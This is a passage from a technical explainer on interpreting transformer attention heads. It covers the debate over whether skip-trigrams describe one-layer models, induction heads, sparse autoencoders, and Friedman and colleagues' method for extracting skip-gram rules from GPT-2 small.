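Chris Olah, the corresponding author of the 2021 paper, welcomed the example and replied that he thinks of it as competition between skip-trigrams. He uses "skip-trigram" to refer to a pair of entries, one in the QK table and one in the OV table. The QK entry represents how strongly the head favors that skip-trigram, and another with a higher entry can interfere with it.

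He compared this to proteins, which bind to other proteins with different affinities. A protein with a higher affinity can block one with a lower affinity. Predictions about what will happen in a cell have to account for this, but it still isn't wrong to describe proteins by their affinities. Olah likewise regards competition for attention as a second-order interaction between units that are still the right ones.

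A good argument for this view is that the two tables and the softmax are enough to calculate the behaviour of both heads in the exclusive-or task, including the competition. A score of 5 for B has a definite meaning in any text, because it fixes the ratio between the attention that B receives and the attention that any other token receives. Describing what happens therefore requires a rule for combining the existing objects, but no new kind of object.

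Olah also suspected that the 2021 paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" may have been misread to mean that skip-trigrams don't affect each other. He explained that "independent" describes the models, meaning that each head implements its own set of skip-trigrams and the heads' outputs add up. He conceded that he knew about the competition but "hadn't realized it could give rise to this behavior", and he planned to add a clarification to the paper.

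Shlegeris and Olah were largely addressing different claims. Shlegeris is right that a one-layer transformer isn't mathematically equivalent to a sum of skip-trigrams, and Olah didn't defend the equivalence. He argued that skip-trigrams are useful units for thinking about the model. Shlegeris didn't deny this, but wrote that he had no idea whether the approximation is useful in practice and had seen no persuasive evidence either way.

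Shlegeris disagrees with Elhage and colleagues about whether the weights are understandable on their own. Elhage and colleagues had written that all parameters of their one-layer model were now "contextualized and understandable". For Shlegeris, a parameter meets this standard only if one can tell its role without knowing more about the other parameters or the data. The score of 5 for B does not meet it, because its purpose is to stop the head from attending to C and D. He adds that even if a particular model implements only skip-trigrams, one can't establish this from the weights alone, because it depends on which tokens occur together.

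"Second-order" also describes how tokens interact, not how much the interaction matters. In the exclusive-or task, the skip-trigrams cancel out and the competition for attention alone determines the output. How important this competition is in language models is an empirical question that can't be resolved by analogy with proteins. Olah's view of the units doesn't seem to have changed much. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), he still describes every attention head by its QK and OV tables, with learned features in place of tokens.

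### Whether an explanation may depend on the data

Shlegeris considered the general lesson more important than the status of skip-trigrams. He was sceptical of any attempt to understand models without reference to their inputs, because a model's internals are closely tied to facts about its data. He thought interpretability researchers should accept this dependence instead of trying to avoid it.

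Olah agreed that researchers should use data. He compared the work to reverse-engineering a computer program, where watching the program run helps a lot. But he ultimately wants to know whether a model will be safe on inputs unlike those researchers have studied, and an explanation that holds only for familiar inputs may fail on the unfamiliar ones. He worries much more about such explanations than about general ones that are incomplete.

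He distinguished two ways to describe the proteins. A "global" story consists of every binding affinity and the rule that higher affinities win. An "on distribution" story lists which proteins block which others in practice. The second is shorter and highlights what usually matters, but it can be wrong when an unusual combination occurs.

The exclusive-or model shows how this can happen. The rules "C means T, unless there is a B" and "D means F, unless there is a B", with the answers swapped after B, correctly describe its behaviour on all four texts. For the text "CQ", which lacks the initial A or B, the rules predict T. But without A or B to absorb attention, both heads attend to C. One adds 3.97 to T and the other adds 3.97 to F, so T and F tie. The full tables predict this tie.

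Olah had a similar experience at Anthropic when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting patterns that began to form a coherent explanation. When he went back to the full range of training text, the explanation no longer held, because the components he had identified were also doing other things, often as their main function. He called the investigation very casual, so it illustrates a risk but is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

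Olah acknowledged that the global story has a weakness too, since it doesn't separate useful skip-trigrams from bugs such as "keep … in bay". He suggested combining the two approaches by starting with the complete list of affinities, adding the information about which substances occur together, and deriving a summary of which ones block each other. For attention heads, this would mean using the weights to determine how strongly tokens compete and the data to determine which competitions take place.

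In practice, the two sides were closer than their principles suggest. Another participant pointed out that researchers had also identified induction heads by their behaviour on particular texts, and that these heads might do other things elsewhere. Olah replied that most of them are at least primarily induction heads. His main evidence was an informal look at their behaviour on many random examples from the data. Reading weights without data can still lead to mistakes. Olah disclosed that a bug in his code for measuring the size of matrices had caused Elhage and colleagues to misunderstand the induction heads in their two-layer model.

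### What trained models do

Shlegeris had only one piece of evidence on how well skip-trigrams describe actual language models. It came from REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Participants tested explanations of model behaviour with causal scrubbing, which replaces a model's internal values with values from other texts that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the model then performs much worse, the explanation is missing something. Some participants looked into skip-trigrams, and Shlegeris reported that they found the model "somewhat but not excellently described" by bigrams and skip-trigrams.

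This is weak evidence, because the summary gives no figure for the accuracy of the approximation and doesn't attribute the shortfall to competition in particular. Competition could be a minor correction, or it could be essential to many predictions. Direct measurements of how often other tokens or features act as distractors came only later, for GPT-2.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* gives better evidence that training can produce heads that use competition between tokens. It describes a one-layer model with two heads, trained on texts that contain two "signal" tokens from 1 to 4 and end in 0. The model must give the completion assigned to that pair, whatever the order of the two signals. The first head learned to attend to 2 if present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head learned the reverse order.

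Each head's output depends on this ranking. Suppose the text is "3 … 3 … 0". The first head attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it can raise the completions for (3,3), (3,4) and (1,3) and leave out (2,3). The second head also attends to 3, which rules out 1 and 4, so it raises only (3,3) and (2,3). The correct pair, (3,3), is the only one that both heads raise. Each head's output thus carries information about tokens that aren't in the text. An OV entry for 3 that omits (2,3) would look arbitrary without the attention scores of the other tokens, much as Shlegeris had argued.

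A list of skip-trigrams could also have solved this task. Each completion for two different signals would get one point for each occurrence of either signal, and each completion for a repeated signal would get 1.5 points per occurrence. For "3 … 3", the pair (3,3) would get three points and every other pair at most two. This scoring explains why a single head with at least four dimensions could solve the task, a result that surprised the researchers. The two-head model relied on competition even though the task didn't require it. The researchers didn't search exhaustively for other solutions, and they sometimes found heads with fewer than three dimensions that split their attention.

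*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) describes a second small model, which learned a simplified version of a task from language research. The original task uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The simplified texts contain a start token, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker where the model must predict the name that wasn't repeated. For example, "John Mary Mary" leads to "John", and "John Mary John" leads to "Mary". With six names, there are 60 possible texts.

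A one-layer model with one head learned to assign a probability of about 0.5 to each of the two names in the text, but couldn't tell which one was correct. With two heads, it solved the task perfectly. It had no MLPs or layer normalisation, and its internal vectors had eight numbers each. Every training batch contained all 60 texts, so the perfect score shows that such a model can represent the solution, but doesn't show that it generalises to new names.

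Adhikari says that skip-gram models provably can't do this computation. That is true of rules that ignore position. "John Mary Mary" and "John Mary John" contain the same names but have different answers, so a list that checks only which names are present gets at most half of the texts right. Adding points for each occurrence doesn't work either. A name that occurs once would have to score higher than both a name that occurs twice and a name that doesn't occur, and a score that rises or falls steadily with the number of occurrences can't do that for all names.

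With the position-specific skip-trigrams that Shlegeris allowed, however, the task is easy. A name gains one point for being the first or second name in the text and loses one for being the third. The name that wasn't repeated ends up with one point, and all others with zero. Unlike the exclusive-or, the task therefore doesn't prove that one-layer transformers can do more than lists of skip-trigrams. One head is still too few, because it has only one OV table and so can't raise a name's logit in one position and lower it in another.

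Two heads could implement this point system without competition between names. One would attend to the first two names and copy them, while the other would attend to the third and subtract it. The trained model partly resembles this, with a first head that attends to the first two names and raises both. The second head mainly favours the correct name over the repeated one, so the two heads' contributions to the repeated name roughly cancel.

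On average, though, the second head attends not just to the third name but also to whichever of the first two isn't repeated, so its attention pattern changes with the text. In a one-layer model, the score between the marker and a name depends only on that name and its position. Every name occurs equally often in every position, whether the text repeats the first name or the second, so the average scores are the same in both cases. The shift in attention can only come from the softmax. As in the model with signal tokens, training produced a head whose behaviour depends on competition between tokens, although a solution without it was available.

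Adhikari also trained the two-head model without position vectors, which rules out the point system. Accuracy fell to about 70%, still above the 50% limit for rules that check only which names are present.

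## 2021 to 2024: From tokens to learned features

In a one-layer model, competition for attention makes heads harder to interpret, but each attention score still comes from a fixed table of token pairs. From the second layer on, such a table is not enough, because the heads' inputs already contain information from elsewhere in the text. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers responded by describing heads in terms of learned features instead of tokens.

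### How attention layers combine

In the attention-only toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the vector at position i after the first layer is

xᵢ = eᵢ + Σₕ Σₘ aʰᵢₘ W_Oʰ W_Vʰ eₘ

After the first layer, the vector xᵢ at position i is the current token's embedding plus whatever each first-layer head has copied from each position. A second-layer head computes its score from two such vectors, sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d. With twelve first-layer heads, each vector has 13 parts, so the score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The term that pairs embedding with embedding is given by a table of token pairs, like the QK table of a one-layer model. The other 168 also depend on first-layer attention weights, and through them on the rest of the text.

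Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for cases where an earlier head's output enters a later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it passes on. If one head moves information from "Madrid" to "mostly" and a later head moves it on to "speaks", the two act like a single "virtual" head that attends from "speaks" to "Madrid". A model with two layers of twelve heads has 144 pairs of an earlier and a later head.

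"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that virtual heads had only a small effect on prediction error in its two-layer model. A comparison of the sizes of weight matrices showed substantial K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, and no other composition. The paper describes most of the remaining heads as, roughly, a larger collection of skip-trigrams. A bug that Olah later disclosed affected the weight comparison, so its details are unreliable, but the result for virtual heads came from running the model.

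### Induction heads

The second-layer heads involved in K-composition were the induction heads from the first section, which complete "Mr Dursley … Mr" with "Dursley". The weights show how these heads find the right token.

1. The previous-token head in the first layer adds W_O′ W_V′ e(Mr), a transformed copy of the embedding of "Mr", to the vector at "Dursley". The induction head computes its key for "Dursley" from this vector.
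2. At the second "Mr", the induction head computes a query from the embedding of "Mr". Its score with "Dursley" contains the term e(Mr)ᵀ M e(Mr), where M = W_Qᵀ W_K W_O′ W_V′. If M gives high values whenever the two tokens are the same, "Dursley" gets a high score.

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the start token and adds almost nothing.

The general rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B can be any tokens. Written out for particular tokens, it would take one pattern for each pair, or 2.5 billion with a vocabulary of 50,000. The skip-trigram "Dursley … Mr Dursley" is shorter, but it leaves out the condition that "Dursley" came directly after an earlier "Mr". Suppose a text consists of 50 different random tokens, followed by the same 50 in the same order. All 50 tokens have already occurred when the second copy begins, so rules that check only which tokens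 are present would predict the next one correctly one time in 50. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on random tokens repeated three times and found that they still attended to the right places.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one and raises the logit of the attended token. They studied 34 transformers during training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed at the same time as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, measured as the drop in prediction error from the 50th token to the 500th. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

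Later work extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic sequences at chance level once all their induction heads were removed. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

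### What MLPs add

A standard transformer has an MLP after each attention layer, which causes a different problem for token tables. Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the current token's embedding and everything the heads have just added, then applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of "Madrid" on a neuron can depend on all the other inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) calls a transformer with one attention layer and one such MLP "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

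Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, avoided the problem by changing the architecture. Their "bilinear" MLP multiplies two weighted sums together instead of applying a nonlinear function to one:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means that one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The result contains only products of pairs of inputs, and one can read the strength of each pair from the weights. Suppose the current token is B and a head puts a weight of a on an earlier token A. The MLP's effect on the logit of C then includes the term

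2a · e(B)ᵀ Q_C W_O W_V e(A)

where Q_C is a symmetric matrix calculated from the MLP's weights and the unembedding of C. Apart from a, this gives one fixed number for each combination of A, B and C.

The tables of an attention-only head have no number for a specific combination of earlier, current and next tokens, which leads to bugs like "keep … in bay". A bilinear MLP could in principle correct these bugs, because it can link "in" to "mind" specifically when "keep" occurred earlier. Pearce and colleagues didn't test whether theirs did.

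Researchers trained a one-layer model with eight heads on TinyStories and looked for skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights were for skip-trigrams in which a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", is followed by a comma or colon. Skip-trigrams were therefore still readable in a model with an MLP, although this was a favourable case because quotation marks in these stories only open or close speech. The weights also leave out the attention scores, so they show what the MLP would do if the head attended to the verb, but not how often the head attends to it.

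The MLP may also counteract simpler rules. For the output "swim", Pearce and colleagues found a strong component that lowers the logit when related words occur in the context. They suggest that it cancels skip-trigram predictions that the attention heads have already made, in favour of predictions based on more context. If so, a correct list of a head's skip-trigrams could still mislead readers about the model's output.

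The method doesn't apply to GPT-2, whose MLPs aren't bilinear. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear MLPs with a modest amount of further training, but they didn't extract skip-trigrams from it. Most researchers instead kept existing models and looked for better units to describe them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons were an obvious candidate, but many respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are active at a time.

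A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these features. It approximates a vector x from inside the language model as

x ≈ b + Σₖ fₖ(x) dₖ

Each dₖ is a fixed direction, which is what "feature" means here. The number fₖ(x) is the feature's activation, or how strongly it is present in x, and b is a constant vector. The SAE computes the activations with an encoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

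The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder and the constants but leaves the language model unchanged. It minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ fₖ(x)

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation of x. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ means fewer active features but a worse approximation.

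A small example shows why sparsity matters. Three unit vectors 120° apart fit in a plane, although it has only two dimensions. Suppose the SAE's encoder computes each activation as the dot product of x with one of these vectors, followed by ReLU. If x is twice the first vector, the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the activations are 2, 0 and 0, and the SAE reproduces x exactly. If x is the sum of the first two vectors, the activations are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the SAE recovers only half of x.

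Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer model. They trained the SAEs on 8 billion vectors, with between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one set of 4,096 features in detail and judged the typical feature to be interpretable. They left open whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

### Which source tokens activate a feature

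In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) extended the method to attention. For each layer of GPT-2 small, they joined the outputs of the twelve heads (before multiplication by the matrix W_O) into vectors of 768 numbers and trained an SAE on these vectors. They joined the heads because a feature might be spread over several of them.

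The first layer was the easiest to decompose. On average, only three features were active at a time, and replacing the layer's output with the SAE's approximation preserved 99% of the layer's benefit for predictions. In the ninth layer, an average of 20 features were active, and the approximation preserved 76%. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random features per layer and considered 97% of them interpretable in the first layer, but only 60% in the ninth. These interpretability figures depend on human judgement of small samples. The heads in the first four layers mainly produced features for single tokens, pairs of adjacent tokens and other simple patterns, as one would expect if their inputs are still close to the text.

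One common type of feature is active when a particular token would come next by induction. In a two-layer model, for example, a feature for "board" is active at the second A in "A board … A", whatever token A is. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of these features. Describing one in terms of particular tokens would still require a separate rule for each A.

To find out which source tokens activate a feature, they used direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, and ignoring constants, a feature's activation is the dot product of the heads' outputs with the feature's encoder vector w. Each head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so for a single head this splits into

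credit of source j = aᵢⱼ · wᵀ W_V xⱼ

The credits add up exactly to the activation before the ReLU. But this split into one part per source works only with the attention weights aᵢⱼ held fixed, because each weight depends on all the sources.

The table applies this to "Madrid mostly speaks", using the attention weights from the first section and an invented feature for "Spanish is likely next". The last column again shows the result if "mostly" has a score of 2 instead of 0.

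| Source token | Effect at full attention | Credit | Credit if "mostly" scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 4 | 2.66 | 1.69 |
| mostly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| speaks | 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 2.95 | 2.06 |

The higher score gives "mostly" more credit, even though it reduces the feature's activation by taking attention from "Madrid". Direct feature attribution correctly describes what the head moved from each position, but it can't show why the head attended there or which tokens it would otherwise have attended to. Shlegeris's objection about competition therefore fully applies to this method.

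### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used features to explain the attention scores as well. They trained SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs of GPT-2 small. For MLPs they used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. This let them write the vector at any position as a sum of features, plus a position vector and the SAEs' errors. Substituting the features into the formula for the score (before the division by √d) gives

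sᵢⱼ = Σₚ Σ_q fₚ(xᵢ) · f_q(xⱼ) · dₚᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_q + terms for position and errors

The activations fₚ and f_q vary with the text, but the last factor depends only on the weights. Its values for all pairs of features form a QK table like the one from 2021, with features in place of tokens. A similar counterpart to the OV table links the features at a source position to the features of the attention output.

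Ge and colleagues applied this to an induction head in the sixth layer. In the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", they studied a feature that is active on the second "Web" and raises the logit of "M". Its activation came mostly from features for "M" at the first "M". The largest contributions to the attention score paired a feature for "Web" at the destination with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at the source. An earlier previous-token head had supplied the source feature. This instance of induction has the form of a skip-gram rule over features, even though the corresponding rule over tokens would need an extra "Web".

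In a second example, a feature in the second layer was active inside square brackets. A feature for the opening bracket activated it, and one for the closing bracket suppressed it, mostly through the same head. At the "3" in "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the final activation, and other features, mainly the one for closing brackets, cancelled about two thirds of that contribution. A rule that mentions only the opening bracket would miss most of what determines the activation.

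Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is similar to theirs. But Ge and colleagues used it to explain particular texts, and they still held the attention weights fixed in their circuits and explained the scores in a separate step. Unlike Friedman and colleagues in 2025, they didn't compile lists of rules for a feature or test how well such lists predict its activation on new texts.

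### What features make possible, and what they cost

Tables of features can describe heads at any depth. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, for instance, looks at QK and OV tables about halfway through Google's Gemma 2, using an SAE with around 16,000 features. A full QK table for these features has about 256 million entries, a tenth the size of a token table for GPT-2.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, where the tokens alone would not explain a head's attention. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention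 weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

A drawback of features is that their meanings can't be looked up. "Madrid" in a token table is the word "Madrid", but feature 1,270 is a list of numbers until someone describes it, usually by reading exemplars, the passages that activate it most. A rule made of three features therefore depends on the accuracy of all three descriptions. Activations also vary in strength. If the activations of two features are 3 and 2 and their table entry is 0.5, they add 3 to the score, but with activations of 0.3 and 0.2 they add only 0.03. A rule that records only whether the features are present ignores this difference. The SAE's error also contributes to the score, and it has no description.

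These drawbacks are smaller in first-layer heads, because many input features correspond to single tokens. This makes early layers the natural place to start extracting rules.

More advanced methods followed in 2025. *Circuit Tracing*, also from Anthropic, replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and traced how features influence each other on a given text, but it still took attention weights as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this made the resulting graphs useless for many texts. They also decomposed the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, using the same basic strategy as Ge and colleagues, and applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

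Kamath and colleagues studied a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The relevant heads searched both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. Their decomposition explains attention scores, but attention also depends on the scores of competing tokens, and they had no automatic way to find the ones that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead splits the space of queries and keys itself into a few interpretable components.

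Explaining individual attention scores may not reveal the general rule. Luger and colleagues studied an early head that, among other things, attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". In individual examples, the score came from a feature for "1" and a feature for the last three digits, which suggested that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried each of these years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

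## 2025: Extracting skip-gram rules from GPT-2 small

In October 2025, Friedman and colleagues at Princeton University described a way to compile general rules for attention heads automatically. For a feature in a head's output, their method lists pairs of input features. Each pair is a skip-gram rule: the output feature becomes active if the first input feature (the key) was active earlier and the second (the query) is active now. They applied the method to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The method derives candidate rules from the model's weights alone, so researchers don't have to guess them from a few passages.

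### What exemplars miss

Friedman and colleagues object that interpreting a feature by reading its exemplars is slow, depends on the reader, and often gives an incomplete or misleading answer.

Kissane and colleagues' interpretability figures for GPT-2 small come from this kind of reading. Two of them inspected the features together, looking for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest passages and in a sample of weaker ones. They considered this a relatively strict standard but still expected mistakes in both directions. Their samples were small, so the 95% confidence interval around the ninth layer's figure of 60% is wide, running from 41% to 77%.

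A language model can write the descriptions instead, but they may still be unreliable. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 best-rated descriptions that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the test words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words to which the neurons responded. One neuron described as responding to days of the week failed to respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence.

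The ratings missed such errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, the five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If 1% of passages contain "2001", there is a 4.9% chance that at least one of the five random passages does. This is only indirect evidence about SAE features, since neurons are harder to describe.

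Exemplars are especially bad at revealing suppression. In an example by Friedman and colleagues, a feature for "English" is active at "speaks" if a Canadian city occurred earlier, unless that city was Montreal. The passages that activate the feature most strongly will mention Vancouver and other cities, and they won't show that Montreal is an exception. Random passages without the feature don't help much either, because most don't mention a Canadian city.

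### An output feature as a sum over input features

The method starts with the output of a single head at position i, before the multiplication by W_O:

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

An SAE trained on these vectors has an encoder vector u for each output feature. Ignoring constants, the feature's activation is ReLU(uᵀyᵢ). A second SAE, trained on the vectors that enter the layer, approximates each xⱼ as a sum of input features, Σₖ fₖ(xⱼ) dₖ. Substituting this sum gives

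activation = ReLU( Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼ · fₖ(xⱼ) · V(k) ), with V(k) = dₖᵀ W_Vᵀ u

V(k), the value score of input feature k, is the feature's effect on this output feature per unit of activation at full attention. It depends only on the weights.

The head's attention score for two positions splits into one term for each pair of features, f_q(xᵢ) · fₖ(xⱼ) · A(q, k), with

A(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K dₖ

A(q, k) is the attention score of the pair, which also depends only on the weights. Ge and colleagues had used this split to explain individual texts. Friedman and colleagues use the two scores together to describe what an output feature does in any text.

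In the "Madrid mostly speaks" example, "Madrid" had a score of 2 and an effect of 4 on an invented output feature for "Spanish is likely next". Suppose two input features are active at "Madrid", one for the word (activation 2) and one for the start of the text (activation 1). If their value scores are 1.9 and 0.2, the effect is 2 × 1.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 4. If a feature for "speaks" has an activation of 1 and its attention scores with these two features are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2. The pair of "Madrid" and "speaks" accounts for most of both numbers, so "Madrid … speaks" is a reasonable rule for the output feature.

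The signs of the two scores determine what kind of rule a pair represents.

| Attention score A(q, k) | Value score V(k) | Effect if k occurred earlier and q is active now |
|---|---|---|
| High | Positive | The head attends to k and activates the output feature (skip-gram rule) |
| High | Negative | The head attends to k and suppresses the output feature (absence rule) |
| Negative | Positive or negative | The head attends less to k, so k has little effect |

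These formulas omit several details, including the SAEs' errors, layer normalisation and the biases in GPT-2's queries and keys. They also omit the constant that an SAE's encoder normally adds before the ReLU. If this constant is negative, a pair with small positive scores may never activate the output feature by itself.

A bigger simplification is that the same key feature has to both attract attention and activate the output feature. Friedman and colleagues mention a possible exception, an output feature that is active whenever the previous token is an adjective. Position features would determine where the head attends, while adjective features would have the high value scores. No single pair would have high scores for both attention and value, so the search described below would have trouble finding a rule.

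### The two sets of features

To get the output features, Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features for each of the 144 heads, or 294,912 features in total. They otherwise followed the method of Kissane and colleagues, whose SAEs each covered a whole layer. An SAE for a single head can't find features spread over several heads. But each of its features depends on only one set of attention weights, whereas rules for the heads' joined outputs would also have to specify which head attends.

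The researchers trained each SAE on 2 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in sequences of 64 tokens (Kissane and colleagues used 128). Some features stop activating during training, so at four points the researchers re-initialised those that had been inactive for the last 12,500 steps.

The input features come from SAEs that Bloom had already published for the residual stream of each layer, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The first layer's SAE has 24,576 features and takes its input before the first attention layer. Like the output SAEs, it has 32 features per dimension of its input vectors.

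Using existing SAEs saves work, but their training didn't reward features that lead to simple rules. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that these features may not be the best units. They suggest training the input and output features together, with a penalty that favours short lists of rules.

### From 604 million pairs to a ranked list

Any input feature can serve as a key or a query, so each output feature has 24,576², or about 604 million, possible pairs. The search narrows these down as follows.

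1. Calculate the value scores of all 24,576 input features and keep the 100 highest as keys.
2. For each of these keys, calculate the attention scores with all 24,576 possible queries and keep the 100 highest. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the 10,000 pairs by one of two methods.
4. Use as many pairs from the top of the ranking as the description should contain.

The first two steps require only about 2.5 million attention scores and keep one in 60,000 possible pairs, but they can discard important pairs. For example, the search never considers an input feature with the 101st-highest value score, even if it receives far more attention than any of the first 100.

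A head's attention scores depend only on W_Q and W_K, so only the value scores differ between its output features. If two output features share a key, that key has the same 100 candidate queries for both. For example, if "keep" has a high value score for two output features, one related to "mind" and one to "bay", then "in" and "at" are candidates for both. This is the 2021 bug with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and it correctly reflects the head's limits.

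The simpler, weight-based ranking sorts the pairs by A(q, k) × V(k) and requires no text. Two negative scores would also give a positive product, but this is unlikely to matter because the candidates have the highest scores of each kind. Pairs with strong connections in the weights rank high even if the two features rarely occur together or are only weakly active when they do.

The gradient-based ranking takes this into account by running the model on text. Friedman and colleagues multiply each pair's attention score by a mask m, which equals 1, and calculate how quickly the output feature's activation would change if m changed slightly. They then average this derivative over a small set of training passages. Where the feature is active, the derivative works out to

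Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (vⱼ − v̄) · f_q(xᵢ) · fₖ(xⱼ) · A(q, k)

Here vⱼ is the effect of source j on the output feature at full attention, and v̄ is the attention-weighted average of these effects. A pair gets a high value if both of its features are often strongly active in the same passage and the key's position activates the output feature more than the other sources do.

In the Madrid example, the pair contributes 1.8 to the attention score, the attention weight is 0.665 and the weighted average is 2.95. The derivative is therefore 0.665 × (4 − 2.95) × 1.8, or about 1.26. If the pair contributed 9.8 instead, the score for "Madrid" would rise to 10, "Madrid" would get almost all the attention, and the derivative would fall to about 0.005. Removing the pair would still reduce the activation from 4.0 to 1.6. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so unlike the weight-based ranking, it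 can underrate a pair that already dominates the head's attention.

The gradient-based ranking also depends on only around 50 passages per output feature, even though the candidate rules come from the weights. Friedman and colleagues used about 100 passages per feature, but roughly half didn't activate it, so the ReLU makes their gradient zero. The others were among the passages that activate the feature most. In their tests with few rules, the rules chosen by this ranking detected more of the features' activations but also produced more false alarms.

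The description of an output feature predicts that the feature is active if at least one of its top rules matches. A rule matches if its query feature has an activation above zero at the current position and its key feature has one there or earlier. A single token can therefore match a rule if it activates both features. The distance between key and query and the strengths of their activations don't matter.

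Adding a rule to such a list can only add predicted activations. The same is true of adding tokens before the current token, since every earlier match remains a match. But in the actual head, an additional token can take attention from the key and switch the output feature off.

### "If … then" and vehicles

Friedman and colleagues use feature 94 of the first head in the first layer as an example of a short description. Three passages that strongly activate it end in "If that's his attitude, then", "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then" and "If you want to take the risk, then". Direct feature attribution traces the activation to "If" in all three. The table lists the published scores for the top pairs and the products of those scores.

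| Key | Value score | Query | Attention score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | 0.139 | then | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | 0.139 | Then | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | 0.139 | you | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | 0.108 | én | 0.076 | 0.0082 |
| Both | 0.108 | position 69 | 0.074 | 0.0080 |
| Both | 0.108 | position 81 | 0.073 | 0.0079 |

The scores look small because they apply per unit of activation. The pair "If" and "then" would add 5 × 5 × 0.132, or 3.3, to the attention score if both had activations of 5.

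The rule "If … then" is enough to explain the three passages, and its product is 1.5 times that of the next pair. A longer list of rules is not necessarily better. Adding "If … you", for example, makes the description predict that the feature is already active at "you" in "If you want to take the risk, then". "Both … én" is hard to interpret, and may be a pair that the weights connect but that hardly ever occurs in text.

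Two of the queries are positions, because the input SAE has to represent GPT-2's position vectors as well as its token embeddings. *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, an informal research note from 2024, found only about 50 position features among the 24,576 in an SAE Bloom had trained for this layer. The first few positions have their own features, while the features for later positions each cover a range. Almost no features responded to both tokens and positions.

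If the labels give the positions where these features are most active, "Both" with position 69 means that "Both" occurred earlier and the current token is roughly the 69th. But Friedman and colleagues used sequences of only 64 tokens. The feature might be weakly active near the end of a sequence, but it would never reach its peak in their data. The search through the weights doesn't check for this, whereas in the gradient-based ranking, a query that is never active has a gradient of zero.

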